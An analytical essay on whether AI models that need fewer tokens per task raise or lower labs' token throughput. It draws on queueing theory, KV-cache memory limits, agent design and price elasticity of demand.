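| Fable 5.1 / Fable 5 | Intelligence Index | 1.7 (output only) | 1 (cached input 0.25) | 1.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra / GPT-5.6 Sol | Coding Agent Index | 0.33 | 2.5 | 1.15 |
| GPT-6 Astra / Fable 5.1 | Intelligence Index | 0.35 (output only) | 1 (cached input 4) | 0.43 |

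Astra is the clearest case of a flagship that needs fewer tokens. It matched Fable 5.1's score on the Intelligence Index using 27,000 output tokens per task, compared with Fable's 78,000. In coding, it used a third of Sol's tokens and scored seven points higher. Astra's price per token is 2.5 times Sol's, so using a third of the tokens should have cut the cost by 17%, but the cost rose by 15%. Most of the tokens Astra saved were probably cheap ones, such as cached text that Sol reread at each extra step.

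Maximum effort is a different amount of effort for each model, so a fair comparison of token efficiency holds the score constant. The table's maximum-effort figures seem to show Anthropic's models becoming less efficient after Mythos Preview, but Fable 5 could still be more token-efficient than earlier Claude models, as Anthropic said. Anthropic cited a coding test on which Fable 5 beat all other frontier models even at medium effort. When Fable 5.1 came out, Artificial Analysis found that some setting of it matched or beat nearly every other model on both score and output tokens. Fable 5.1 could therefore do what Fable 5 did with no more output, though it also had a higher top setting that used many more tokens.

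Google's progress is harder to express in tokens. The newsletter article *Gemini Takes the Lead* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored well above its predecessor on the Intelligence Index with roughly the same number of tokens, so it used fewer tokens per success. Artificial Analysis reports that the Neon version of Gemini 4 costs about 17% less per task than the Carbon version, which could reflect fewer tokens, lower prices or both.

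### Fewer tokens, more computing

A model can use fewer tokens than another and still need more computation, as Arora and Zanette's two original models show. At two operations per parameter for each token, the smaller model's 5,200 tokens take about 16 trillion operations, and the larger model's 4,000 take about 56 trillion. Even allowing for the smaller model's extra mistakes, the larger one needs more than three times as much arithmetic per correct answer. A lab that replaced the smaller model with the larger one would use almost a quarter fewer tokens for the same tasks but need more chips.

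The leading labs keep their models' sizes secret, so price has to serve as the measure of how much computing a task uses. According to *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens*, in late 2025 Claude Opus 4.5 ran the Intelligence Index with 48 million tokens for $1,498, GPT-5.1 with 81 million for $859, and Gemini 3 Pro with 92 million for $1,201. Opus 4.5 used the fewest tokens but cost the most. However, price includes the lab's profit, which can differ between models. In April, the Mythos preview's 226,000 tokens on BrowseComp cost about the same as Opus 4.6's 1.11 million. Mythos 5 was priced 60% lower than the preview, and at that price the preview's tokens would have cost about 40% as much as Opus 4.6's. The equal cost in April may therefore reflect pricing more than computing.

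Labs can also reduce the number of tokens an expensive model writes by giving some of the writing to a cheaper one. Chen and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write compressed reasoning and a 0.6-billion-parameter model to turn it into an answer. The larger model wrote up to about 60% fewer tokens, and the pair kept its accuracy. The smaller model's answers averaged under 1,000 tokens, which cost about as much as 100 tokens from the larger one. If the larger model writes 4,000 tokens instead of 10,000 and the smaller one adds 1,000, the total token count falls by half, which understates the 59% fall in cost.

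On tasks the small model could already do fairly well, this training tended to teach the large model to write almost nothing, because writing nothing carried no penalty and the pair still got many answers right. Chen and colleagues fixed this by rewarding the large model only for improving on what the small model achieved alone.

Differences between tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, can also make token counts misleading. Nous Research found that open models wrote between 3 and 3.4 characters per token. At those rates, a 12,000-character chain of reasoning takes 4,000 or about 3,500 tokens. A model that moves from 3 to 3.4 characters per token appears to reason 12% more briefly but writes the same text. The change does save some passes through the model, since the chips run it once per token, but the reasoning is no better. A lab with spare capacity that switched in the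 other direction would report 13% more tokens for the same text.

Customers can check for this in their input by sending the same text to both models and comparing the bills, but they can't check hidden reasoning this way because they never see the text of that reasoning.

### Longer tasks

Even if models need fewer tokens for any given job, people may give them bigger jobs. Anthropic says that Fable 5 can work on its own for longer than any earlier Claude model and stay focused across millions of tokens. In early testing, the payments company Stripe used it to make a change throughout a codebase of 50 million lines. The change took a day, and Stripe estimated that a team working by hand would have needed more than two months. Mythos 5 spent over a week on a genomics project, with only high-level guidance from people.

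Tokens per completed task is an awkward measure for work the old model could never finish. By that measure, the old model needed infinitely many tokens per success, and any model that finishes is an improvement. But customers wouldn't have kept paying for failed attempts. They would have given the work to people, and the lab would have served no tokens for it.

The newest Claude model uses far more tokens than its rivals. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports that the model, at maximum effort, used 275 million output tokens on the Intelligence Index, against a median of 72.8 million for comparable models. It scored 65, the highest of any model, and each task took 44 minutes and cost $26.54. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* lists 54.3 million output tokens and a score of 57 for Astra, on what appears to be the same version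 of the index. Fable 5.2 therefore used about five times as many output tokens as Astra and scored eight points higher.

Fable 5.2 also read 28.3 billion tokens during the test, about 100 for each one it wrote. A total that combines the two therefore mostly measures how often an agent rereads its history. Halving the model's output would cut that total by only half a percent, not counting any rereading this avoided. It would still lower the bill noticeably, because an output token costs 200 times as much as one read from the cache.

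Comparing such counts over time is risky because benchmarks also change. On September 1, 2026, Artificial Analysis listed Fable 5.1 at 66 points and $3.76 per task. Eight days later, it listed the same model, at the same effort setting, at 53 points and $7.63 per task. Artificial Analysis had evidently revised the index, and the new tasks were harder and used more tokens. Customers' tasks probably also become harder and use more tokens, but more gradually.

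The load on a lab's chips depends on the average number of tokens per task across everything customers send. Suppose every task takes 1 million tokens, and a new model does the same tasks with 500,000. If one task in ten is now a long project that takes 20 million, the average still rises to 2.45 million. In the coding log that Zhu and colleagues collected, a few very long requests already pulled the average far above the typical request, so it wouldn't take many more of them to cancel a large gain in efficiency.

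## Does finishing tasks faster raise token throughput?

Suppose that a new model does need fewer tokens for the same jobs. The usual argument that the lab's usage will then rise has four premises:

1. The fleet is full.
2. The new model needs fewer tokens per task than the old one.
3. The lab gives the freed capacity to customers.
4. Customers have more tasks to hand over.

If "usage" means tasks, the conclusion follows. If it means tokens, it doesn't, because there are more tasks but each one is smaller.

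OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) comes close to making this argument. It describes a "compute-constrained world" in which demand for models grows faster than capacity, and lists two kinds of improvement. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 to do more work per token, and its engineers got more tokens out of the same chips. For example, rewriting the low-level code that runs on the chips helped cut the cost of serving by 20%. If that means each token takes 20% less chip time, the same fleet can process 25% more tokens. Training the model to complete tasks more directly doesn't increase the number of tokens the fleet can produce, but it lets the fleet complete more tasks with the same number of tokens.

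Microsoft AI's *Optimizing the frontier* also conflates the two. It reports using "significantly fewer tokens" at equal or better quality, in many cases saving 50–90% of the cost of chips. But Microsoft's coding model used only 10% fewer tokens at the median than two small competitors, which can't explain a saving of 50% or more. Most of the saving probably comes from using smaller models. Microsoft says a version for Excel is small enough to run on older Nvidia chips.

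Robonomics' newsletter article *Token Optimization* presents both sides. The pessimistic case is that if a model reasons three times as efficiently, the lab bills two-thirds less for the same task. This assumes the number of tasks stays fixed. The optimistic case is that companies that had cut back because of the cost would return, which assumes a backlog of tasks.

The premises may fail in practice. Some labs' chips are fully used only at certain hours, and not every new model uses fewer tokens. A lab may also move the freed chips to research, a shift that Dwarkesh Patel's interview with Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, treats as already under way. How many more tasks customers would submit is a separate question about demand. Even if all four premises are true, they don't determine whether token throughput rises.

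### When the fleet is full

If a fleet running at full capacity processes *X* tokens per second and each task takes *k* tokens, the fleet completes *X*/*k* tasks per second. Halving *k* doubles the number of tasks completed per second but does not change *X*.

This assumes that an average token takes as much chip time as before. If it doesn't, *X* changes too:

token throughput = available chip time / chip time per token

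A larger model usually takes more chip time per token but can still cost less per task, as Dylan Patel said of Claude Mythos and Opus 4.6 in an April 2026 interview that Versolexis reposted. Suppose a larger model needs a fifth as many tokens per task, but each token takes four times as much chip time. Each task then takes 80% as much chip time, so a fully used fleet of chips completes 25% more tasks even though its token throughput falls by 75%.

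A new tokenizer can also change the token count substantially. According to the investor Tunguz, Willison measured 1.46 times as many tokens for the same text with Opus 4.7. The creator of Claude Code acknowledged that Anthropic had raised rate limits to make up for the increase.

### Little's law

When the fleet has spare capacity, the number of tasks depends on how quickly customers come back with the next one. A result from queueing theory called Little's law connects the number of people in a system to the time they spend there:

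average number in the system = throughput × average time in the system

*Quantifying Performance Models*, a textbook chapter, explains Little's law using the example of a pub. If one customer leaves every hour and customers stay for three and a half hours on average, there are three and a half people in the pub on average. It doesn't matter who leaves first or how regularly people arrive.

Lazowska, Zahorjan and colleagues (1984), in *Quantitative System Performance*, derive the law in a chapter called *Fundamental Laws*. Watch a system for some period and add up the time that all the requests spend in it. Dividing this total by the length of the period gives the average number of requests present. Dividing it by the number of completed requests gives the average time per request. Throughput is the number of completed requests divided by the length of the period, so multiplying it by the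 average time per request gives the average number present. (Requests that are only partly inside the period cause a small error, which shrinks as the period gets longer.)

Now suppose *N* users take turns with a computer. Each waits *R* seconds for a result, then spends *Z* seconds reading it and preparing the next request. A full round takes *R* + *Z* seconds, so by Little's law

*N* = throughput × (*R* + *Z*)

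Solving for the waiting time gives the response-time law:

*R* = *N* / throughput − *Z*

In an example from Lazowska and colleagues, 64 users think for 30 seconds between requests, and the system completes two requests per second. The response time is 64/2 − 30 = 2 seconds. At 1.9 requests per second, the response time would be 3.7 seconds. An upgrade that cuts the response time from 3.7 seconds to 2 therefore feels almost twice as fast, but users complete only 5% more requests because they spend most of their time thinking.

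Another example in the same chapter uses measurements from a shared computer that was short of memory, as a rack of AI chips can be. The computer had 23 users and completed 0.45 requests per second, with an average response time of 30 seconds. On average, only 1.9 requests were in memory at a time, so by Little's law each stayed there for an average of 1.9/0.45 = 4.2 seconds. Requests spent the other 26 seconds waiting for memory.

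If each request had needed half as long in memory, the computer could have completed up to 0.9 requests per second, twice as many as before, and the response time would have fallen to about 4 seconds, a seventh of what it was. A sharp fall in waiting times at an AI lab is therefore a poor guide to how much more work its fleet is doing.

### When the fleet has spare capacity

With spare capacity, nobody has to queue for chips. If a task takes *k* output tokens and the user receives *s* output tokens per second, the wait is *k*/*s* seconds. Together, *N* users then generate

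output tokens per second = *Nk* / (*Z* + *k*/*s*)

Suppose a user pauses for 60 seconds between tasks, each task takes 6,000 output tokens, and the model writes 100 per second. The model works for 60 seconds and the user pauses for 60, so the user completes 30 tasks an hour. A lab can halve the completion time by halving the number of tokens or by doubling the speed:

| Model | Completion time | Tasks per hour, each user | Output tokens per second, each user |
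|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 60 s | 30 | 50 |
| Half as many tokens per task | 30 s | 40 | 33 |
| Twice the per-user speed | 30 s | 40 | 67 |

Both new models finish a task in 30 seconds and let the user complete a third more tasks, so a user couldn't tell them apart by timing them. But the lab serves a third fewer tokens with one and a third more with the other.

Halving the tokens halves the time the model spends on each task, but the user still takes 60 seconds to come back. The model therefore generates tokens for only a third of the time instead of half, at the same speed as before.

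If there is no pause, *Z* is zero and the formula reduces to *Ns*, which doesn't depend on *k* because the model writes continuously. Halving *k* then takes each user from 60 tasks an hour to 120, but token use stays at 100 per second. An example is a program that works through a long list of documents overnight, starting each one as soon as it finishes the last.

The effect of a small change depends on how each round is split between the user's pause and the model's writing. If users pause for half of each round, a model that needs 1% fewer tokens per task lowers token throughput by about 0.5% and raises task throughput by about 0.5%. If they pause for 90% of each round, token throughput falls by about 0.9% and task throughput rises by only 0.1%.

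A coding agent writes no tokens while its tools run, so tool time acts like a pause. Suppose each task in the example also includes 90 seconds of tool use. A round then takes 210 seconds, and each user completes about 17 tasks an hour and averages 29 tokens per second. If the new model halves its tokens by reasoning more briefly but runs the same tools, each user completes 20 tasks an hour and averages 17 tokens per second. If it instead takes half as many steps, tool time also falls to 45 seconds, and each user completes 27 tasks an hour and averages 22 tokens per second. Taking fewer steps reduces token throughput less than reasoning more briefly does, because users start their next task sooner. Faster tools would raise token throughput without any change in the model.

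Some users never wait for the model. A developer running several agents at once may always have a finished result to check. If each check takes 60 seconds, the developer gets through 60 tasks an hour, and faster agents don't raise that number. Halving the tokens per task would then halve the developer's token use. *Quantifying Performance Models* describes a similar limit in a database server, where doubling the speed of the busiest disk raised maximum throughput by only 32% because another disk became the bottleneck.

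The number of tasks may also be fixed for reasons unrelated to speed. A company that summarizes every customer call needs one summary per call. If it switches to a model that needs half the tokens per summary, it will use half as many tokens in total, unless it finds other uses for the model.

### Full enough to stay full

A fleet that is full with the old model may not be full with the new one. Each user in the earlier example wants 50 output tokens per second, so one million of them are just enough to fill a fleet that can generate 50 million per second.

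Suppose there are 1.2 million users. The fleet can complete 8,333 tasks per second, so by the response-time law each task takes 1,200,000/8,333 − 60 = 84 seconds, including 24 seconds of queueing. The new model needs half the tokens, so each user needs 33 tokens per second, or 40 million across all users. The queue disappears and completion time falls from 84 seconds to 30. The fleet completes 60% more tasks, but token throughput falls by 20%.

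The new model leaves token throughput unchanged only if there are at least 1.5 million users. With 1.5 million users, each would have queued for 60 seconds per task under the old model, the same length of time as their pause between tasks. In general, when a model halves the tokens per task, the fleet stays full only if users were already queueing for at least as long as they pause. In practice, labs often turn people away with usage limits, so the backlog may consist of people who have reached a limit.

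A fleet may be full for only part of the day. The fleet in the earlier example can complete 100 tasks per second and faces demand for 120 per second during four busy hours and 60 during the other twenty. With the old model, it completes 5.76 million tasks a day if users it can't serve give up. Halving the tokens per task lets it serve everyone in the busy hours too, which raises the total to 6.05 million. The fleet then completes 5% more tasks with 47% fewer tokens, so its token throughput changes much more like that of a fleet with spare capacity than that of a full one.

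### Why a few long tasks matter so much

An average may not show which tasks got shorter, and this matters for queues. Yang, Jiao and Xu (2024), in *A Queueing Theoretic Perspective on Low-Latency LLM Inference with Variable Token Length*, timed the model Llama 2 7B on a single Nvidia A100 chip. With a 128-token prompt, writing 128 tokens took 2.9 seconds and writing 1,024, eight times as many, took 23.5 seconds, about eight times as long. Making the prompt eight times as long, from 64 to 512 tokens, added only 8% to the time.

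They then calculated how long requests queue if they arrive at random and the chip handles one at a time:

average queueing time = *λ* × average of *S*² / (2 × (1 − *ρ*))

Here *λ* is the number of requests that arrive per second, *S* is how long a request takes, and *ρ* is the fraction of the time the chip is busy. If every request takes 60 seconds and the chip is busy 90% of the time, the average request queues for 270 seconds. If requests take 30 seconds and arrive at the same rate, the chip is busy 45% of the time and the average request queues for about 12 seconds.

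The formula contains the square of *S*, so a few very long requests can cause most of the queueing. If 99% of requests take 10 seconds, 1% take 1,000, and the chip is busy 80% of the time, requests wait about 17 minutes on average. If the lab cuts the longest requests to 100 seconds, the average wait falls to about 7 seconds. Yang and colleagues recommend capping output length for this reason, though users whose answers exceed the cap get only part of them. A model that reaches the same answer in less text would reduce queueing without cutting the answer off.

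The effect is weaker in real systems because they handle many requests together, so a short request doesn't have to wait for a long one to finish. The example still suggests that a model that saves tokens on its longest tasks relieves a busy fleet more than one that saves the same total on easy questions.

When the number of arrivals stays the same, shorter queues add tasks only if some people would otherwise have given up. Yang and colleagues also model these impatient users. Halving the length of answers keeps some of them from leaving, which recovers a little of the lost token throughput.

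### Shorter contexts, more tokens

Shorter tasks can raise token throughput on a full fleet in one way. Shorter requests have smaller KV caches, so more of them fit in memory at once and each pass through the model produces more tokens.

Nie, Si and Zhou (2026), in *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Stability Analysis of LLM Inference*, work out how many requests a set of chips can sustain. Let *p* be the length of the prompt and *o* the length of the output. When the model writes its first token, the request takes up *p* + 1 tokens' worth of memory. By the last it takes up *p* + *o*. Adding up the memory it holds at each step of decode gives

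memory use over the request's lifetime = *po* + *o*(*o* + 1)/2

The prompt also adds a usually small term during prefill. If the chips have room for *M* tokens of cache and each step takes *b* seconds, they can complete at most *M* / (*b* × lifetime memory use) requests per second.

Multiplying by *o* gives the output tokens per second, which come to about

*M* / (*b* × (*p* + *o*/2))

The expression *p* + *o*/2 is the average length of the context while the model is writing. With a prompt of 2,000 tokens and an answer of 6,000, the average is 5,000. If the new model's answer is 3,000 tokens, the average falls to 3,500. The chips can then write 43% more tokens per second, so they complete 2.9 times as many tasks instead of twice as many.

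The gain depends on how much of the context the model wrote itself. With a prompt of 20,000 tokens, the same change adds about 7% to output, and with 100,000 tokens it adds almost nothing. A coding agent with a very long history therefore gains little from shorter reasoning unless the history also gets shorter.

When Nie and colleagues tested their formula on real chips, its predictions were typically within 10%. They prove that if requests arrive faster than the limit, the queue grows forever under any scheduling policy. *Flow-Controlled Scheduling for LLM Inference with Provable Stability Guarantees* (2026) measures a request's load in the same way and also concludes that no scheduling method can handle more. So a lab can't exceed this limit by changing how it schedules requests, but shorter requests raise it.

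The formula assumes that memory is the bottleneck and that every step takes about the same time. If the chips' arithmetic speed is the bottleneck instead, shorter contexts help less, because each new token still has to go through the whole model.

### Agents that take fewer steps

An agent rereads its history at each step, so its total input grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Robonomics' *Token Myth* gives the example of a ten-step coding task whose input grows from 5,000 tokens at the first step to 80,000 at the last. If the input grows by the same amount at each step, the total is 425,000 tokens. An agent that needed only the first five steps would read about 108,000, a quarter as many.

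With caching, the chips process only 80,000 tokens of new text over the ten steps and 38,000 over the five, so the amount of new text grows in proportion to the number of steps. The amount of cached text they reread still grows with the square of that number.

In an example from UT Austin course slides from fall 2026, a code review with 30,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens costs 10.5 cents without caching and 3.75 cents if 25,000 of the input tokens are already cached. The provider charges 25% extra to store those tokens, so the first review costs about 12.4 cents, but two reviews together cost less with caching than without it.

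A cached record is useful only if the new prompt begins with exactly the same text. OpenAI's coding agent therefore adds new material only at the end of the conversation and always lists its tools in the same order. OpenAI also shortens the history without changing the model, by limiting each tool result to 10,000 tokens unless the model specifies a different limit, and by leaving out some tool descriptions until the model needs them.

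The effect of fewer steps on a full fleet depends on which tokens one counts. Suppose the model in the coding example writes 500 tokens at each step. With the prices on the slides standing in for chip time, a cached token costs a tenth as much as a new input token and an output token costs five times as much:

| | Ten steps | Five steps |
|---|---|---|
| New input tokens | 80,000 | 38,000 |
| Cached input tokens | 345,000 | 70,000 |
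| Output tokens | 5,000 | 2,500 |
| Total cost, in new input tokens | 139,500 | 57,800 |

The five-step agent needs 41% as much computing per task, so a fully used fleet of chips could complete 2.4 times as many tasks. It would write 21% more output tokens per second but process 38% fewer tokens in total, counting both those read and those written, because most of the tokens the agent no longer needs are reread ones, which take little computing. A lab that made this change would therefore report growth if it published only its output tokens and a sharp fall if it published all its tokens, even though its chips were just as busy as before.

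### Parallel agents

A lab can also finish a task sooner by splitting it among several agents that work at the same time. The user in the earlier example pauses for 60 seconds between tasks of 6,000 output tokens. Suppose four agents each write a quarter of those tokens, and a lead agent writes another 1,500 to plan the work and combine the results. The lead agent takes 15 seconds and the other four, working in parallel, take another 15, so the task takes 30 seconds.

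That is the same completion time as with half the tokens or twice the speed, so the user again completes 40 tasks an hour. But each task now takes 7,500 tokens, so the user receives 83 tokens per second, up from 50, and a fleet with spare capacity serves two-thirds more tokens. A full fleet already generates as many tokens as it can, so the shorter completion time doesn't raise its throughput. Since each task takes 25% more tokens, it completes 20% fewer tasks.

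Splitting a task among several agents can take fewer tokens, because each agent has a shorter history to reread. If each step adds the same amount of text, one agent that takes 40 steps reads 820 times that amount in total. Four agents that take ten steps each read 55 times that amount each, or 220 in total. Another ten steps for a lead agent bring the total to 275, about a third of what the single agent reads. Much of this saving disappears if the parts of the task aren't independent and each agent has to know what the others found.

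Having several agents attempt the same task is more wasteful. If each attempt succeeds half the time, an agent that retries until it succeeds needs two attempts on average. Four agents that start together and all run to the end use four attempts, and at least one succeeds 94% of the time if their mistakes are independent. That is about 4.3 attempts per success, which uses more than twice as many tokens but produces a result in the time one attempt takes.

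### The cases side by side

In the table below, "tokens" means output tokens per second across the whole fleet unless otherwise noted, and the number of users and the length of their pauses stay the same. Smaller batches can raise per-user speed, but they use more chip time per token, as Erdil calculated. Better software and chips can also raise it, sometimes with less chip time per token.

| Why tasks finish sooner | State of the fleet | Effect on tokens | Effect on tasks |
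|---|---|---|---|
| Half as many tokens per task | Full, with a long backlog | Unchanged, or up if contexts get much shorter | Double or more |
| Half as many tokens per task | Full, with a short backlog | Fall | Rise, but less than double |
| Half as many tokens per task | Spare capacity, users pause between tasks | Fall | Rise, but less than double |
| Half as many tokens per task | Spare capacity, next task starts at once | Unchanged | Double |
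| Half as many tokens per task | Spare capacity, number of tasks fixed | Halve | Unchanged |
| Agent takes fewer steps | Full, with a long backlog | Output rises; the total with rereading can fall | Rise |
| Larger model that needs fewer tokens | Full, with a long backlog | Fall | Rise only if each task takes less chip time |
| Higher per-user speed from smaller batches | Full | Fall | Fall |
| Higher per-user speed from better software or chips | Full, with a long backlog | Rise if each token takes less chip time | Rise in the same proportion |
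| Higher per-user speed from any source | Spare capacity, users pause between tasks | Rise | Rise |
| Parallel agents that use more tokens | Full | About the same | Fall |
| Parallel agents that use more tokens | Spare capacity, users pause between tasks | Rise | Rise |

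## Whether new demand fills the freed capacity

In those examples, users bring more work only because they wait less. But a model that needs half the tokens also halves the bill for each task, so customers may give it work they used to skip or do themselves.

Economists call this extra use rebound, and the classic case is coal. In 1865, the English economist William Stanley Jevons observed that coal consumption had soared even though Watt's steam engine needed less coal for a given job (Fortune, 2026). *Position* (2026), a paper on taxing tokens, summarizes his explanation that better engines made steam power cheaper, so more people used it.

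Rebound can also be partial. If a more efficient engine would save 50 tons of coal at the same level of use, but extra use burns 20 tons, the rebound is 40% and consumption falls by 30 tons. In the Jevons paradox, rebound exceeds 100%, so total consumption rises. For AI, tokens correspond to the coal and completed tasks to the work the engine did.

### The condition for tokens

Suppose customers pay *c* dollars per token and a task takes *k* tokens, so a task costs *ck*. Let the number of tasks they want vary as that cost to the power −*e*, where *e* is the price elasticity of demand. With *e* = 0.5, for example, a 1% lower price brings in about 0.5% more tasks. Multiplying the number of tasks by the tokens each one takes gives

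tokens demanded ∝ *k* × (*ck*)^(−*e*) = *c*^(−*e*) × *k*^(1 − *e*)

If the price per token stays the same, halving *k* has these effects:

| Elasticity *e* | Tasks demanded | Tokens demanded |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unchanged | −50% |
| 0.5 | +41% | −29% |
| 1 | +100% | Unchanged |
| 1.5 | +183% | +41% |

So token demand rises only if *e* is greater than 1. A cut in the price per token, by contrast, raises token demand at any *e* above zero, because each task still takes as many tokens as before. Evidence that people use more tokens when tokens get cheaper therefore doesn't show that they would use more tokens if each task needed fewer.

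The threshold of 1 does apply to chips when better software reduces the chip time each token takes. If each token takes half the chip time and the lab halves its price to match, demand for chip time rises only if token use more than doubles.

The table also assumes that customers get the whole saving, which they often don't. GPT-6 Astra used a third as many tokens as GPT-5.6 Sol on coding tasks, but each task still cost 15% more, partly because OpenAI charged more per token. Customers with an *e* of 1.5 who cared only about price would give Astra 19% fewer tasks than Sol and so use 73% fewer tokens.

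### When the lab was already turning work away

A full fleet already serves less than customers want, so a drop in demand may only reduce how much work the lab turns away. Suppose customers want 1.5 times as many tokens as the fleet can produce, and the lab limits their usage to match capacity. With *e* = 0.5, halving *k* lowers demand to 1.06 times capacity. The fleet stays full and completes twice as many tasks with the same number of tokens, even though demand is inelastic. If the next model halves *k* again, demand falls to 0.75 times capacity and a quarter of the fleet is idle.

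| Elasticity *e* | Demand ÷ capacity, *k* halved | Demand ÷ capacity, *k* quartered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 1.06 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 1.5 | 2.12 | 3.00 |

The size of the backlog therefore matters as much as the elasticity. With *e* = 0.5 and demand at 1.5 times capacity, a model can use 56% fewer tokens per task before any chips fall idle. If demand is only 1.1 times capacity, the figure is 17%. Outsiders can't tell which is closer to the truth. The Futurum survey counted the companies that had run into limits, but it didn't measure how much more they would have used without those limits.

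Once the fleet has spare capacity, the lab can fill it by lowering the price per token. At *e* = 0.5, raising utilization from 0.75 back to full would take a 44% price cut.

Subscribers don't fit the formula, because an extra task costs them nothing until they reach a limit. If the limit counts tokens, a subscriber who always uses up the allowance will still do so with the new model, but on twice as many tasks. A subscriber who never reaches the limit sees no change in price and uses fewer tokens, apart from those used on any extra tasks that result from shorter waits. Anthropic expected few subscribers to reach its weekly limits, but those few use far more tokens each than the rest.

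### Estimates from market data

Comparing expensive models with cheap ones is a poor way to measure *e*, because the expensive ones are usually better. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can use hundreds of models, a plot of model price against usage is almost flat. Taken literally, the plot would mean customers hardly care about price.

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, get around this by comparing companies that host the same open model on OpenRouter, which served more than 100 trillion tokens in 2025. When one host changes its price, the model stays the same, so a change in that host's traffic should mostly reflect the price. From 32,539 daily observations, they get three estimates, all of which also adjust for speed, delay and the length of text the host accepts:

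| Differences the estimate removes | Elasticity |
|---|---|
| Between dates | −0.55 |
| Between dates and between models | −1.08 |
| Between models on each date, and between hosts of each model | −1.11 |

They prefer the last estimate. Its standard error of 0.22 gives a 95% range for *e* of roughly 0.7 to 1.5. If the whole market responded this way, halving the tokens per task could change token demand by anywhere from −20% to +45%.

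The market as a whole almost certainly responds less. A host that cuts its price by 10% and gains 11% more traffic may have taken nearly all of the increase from another host of the same model, in which case total use barely changes. OpenRouter's software also picks the host for many requests, partly by price, so some of the measured response comes from the software rather than from customers' decisions. Because hosts can take traffic from each other, Demirer and colleagues conclude that a Jevons effect is unlikely in the short run. They don't rule one out over a longer period, since companies take time to decide what to use AI for.

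The same problem affects any one lab, because a lab that lowers its prices can fill its chips by winning customers from its rivals, even if the world's total token use falls.

The estimate also covers only open models, because closed ones cost nearly the same wherever they are sold. People who shop around for the cheapest host of an open model are probably more sensitive to price than companies that pay for the best Claude or GPT model.

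Demirer and colleagues also found that total token use on OpenRouter continued along its existing trend after most major model releases. Claude 3.7 Sonnet took its traffic almost one for one from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was fast and cheap but not among the most capable models, seemed to add new use, as did Grok Code Fast 1, a cheap coding model from Elon Musk's AI company. These before-and-after comparisons have no control group, so a large new customer who arrived in the same week would look like an effect of the release. Still, they fit the idea that a better flagship mostly replaces the old one, while a cheap, fast model can bring in new work.

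### A simulation, then data

Customers may also change how they do each task. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, call this a "structural Jevons paradox". When tokens get cheaper, companies redesign their agents to reason longer, keep more text in memory and call more tools, so *k* goes back up. In their simulation, a 50% price cut increased reasoning depth by 45%, memory by 38% and tool use by 25%, and the elasticity of token demand was 1.42. At that elasticity, halving the price multiplies token use by about 2.7 and raises spending by about a third.

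The simulation contains only the theory's mechanisms, with parameters that Zhang and Zhang chose. The simulated 1.42 shows that the theory can produce a Jevons effect, but it isn't evidence about what customers do.

The effect is much harder to find in a later version of the paper, which uses OpenRouter data. Zhang and Zhang use tokens per request to measure how elaborate the work is, and estimate how tokens per request respond to price. The estimated elasticity ranges from −0.12 to +0.19 depending on the method, so they can't tell whether cheaper tokens make requests longer or shorter. They set the elasticity to zero in the rest of their calculations.

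They also estimate that, among models of similar measured capability, one that costs 1% more typically gets about 0.7% less use (an elasticity of 0.7). This figure is too low if expensive models have strengths that benchmarks miss. It is also hard to reconcile with sellers' behavior, because a seller facing an elasticity below 1 could earn more by raising its price and serving fewer tokens. Another estimate, based on labs' price changes to existing models, is 0.87, with a range from 0.36 to 1.49. These estimates all include customers switching between models, so they don't measure how total use responds to price.

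More data of the same kind may not help much. List prices changed in only 3.5% of the weekly observations, since labs usually set a price at launch and keep it. Zhang and Zhang tried to use the arrival of DeepSeek's cheap models in January 2025 as a natural experiment, but their method gave about the same answer for all the other eight-week windows they tried, because it was measuring the ordinary difference between cheap and expensive models.

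### The Silicon Data index

Outside academic work, the case for a Jevons paradox in AI often rests on a chart. In *Cheaper Tokens, Bigger Bills*, Torsten Slok (2026), chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, describes the Silicon Data LLM Token Expenditure Index as a measure of total spending on language models. The index had roughly doubled since late 2025, although the price of a token had fallen by more than 90% since 2023. Slok called this "Jevons paradox in action", and Fortune repeated the argument five days later.

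But the index tracks prices rather than total spending. The note under Slok's chart defines it as a price per million tokens, and Salas, in *LLM Token Expenditure Index*, describes it as the average price that customers pay across more than 400 models, weighted by expenditure. If a company moves from a $2 model to a $4 model and halves its token use, its average price doubles but its spending stays the same. A rising index therefore suggests that customers were buying more expensive tokens, but it doesn't measure how many they bought. The two halves of Slok's comparison also start in different years.

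People could make the opposite mistake when the index falls. Okoone's *AI token spending has fallen 20% from its may peak* reports that it stood at 1.62 by August, 20% below its May peak. Companies may simply have moved to cheaper models. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that the trading firm Citadel Securities attributed the decline to a split between the few technology companies that can afford the best models and others, who use "everyday" AI. The chief economist of Ramp, which tracks business spending, saw no rush of demand for the best models as tokens got cheaper.

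Other figures do count tokens but don't isolate the effect of price. The FinOps Foundation, an industry group for managing technology costs, cites AT&T, which went from about 8 billion tokens a day to 27 billion with multi-agent systems. It also says that agents and reasoning models use five to 30 times as many tokens per task as a chat does. If AT&T had moved all its work from chat to agents at the low end of that range, using 3.4 times as many tokens would mean it was doing about a third fewer tasks. Zhang and Zhang find that coding agents' tokens per request rose from 41,000 in March 2026 to 118,000 in October. Prices for a given level of capability were falling at the time, but the agents were also taking on harder work.

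### Better models at the same time

Models became more capable as they became cheaper, so it is very hard to attribute the growth in use to efficiency. People may use AI more because a task costs less or because the new model can do tasks that the old one couldn't.

Many customers seem to have chosen more capable models over lower bills. The lowest price for a model as good as GPT-4 fell about a thousandfold in two years, according to Demirer and colleagues, yet the average price customers paid per token hardly changed during 2025. Over the same year, the median capability score, weighted by tokens, rose from 0.30 to 0.44. Prices for the best models went up in some cases. Tunguz notes that the price of Google's flagship rose from $1.50 to $12 per million output tokens over four generations.

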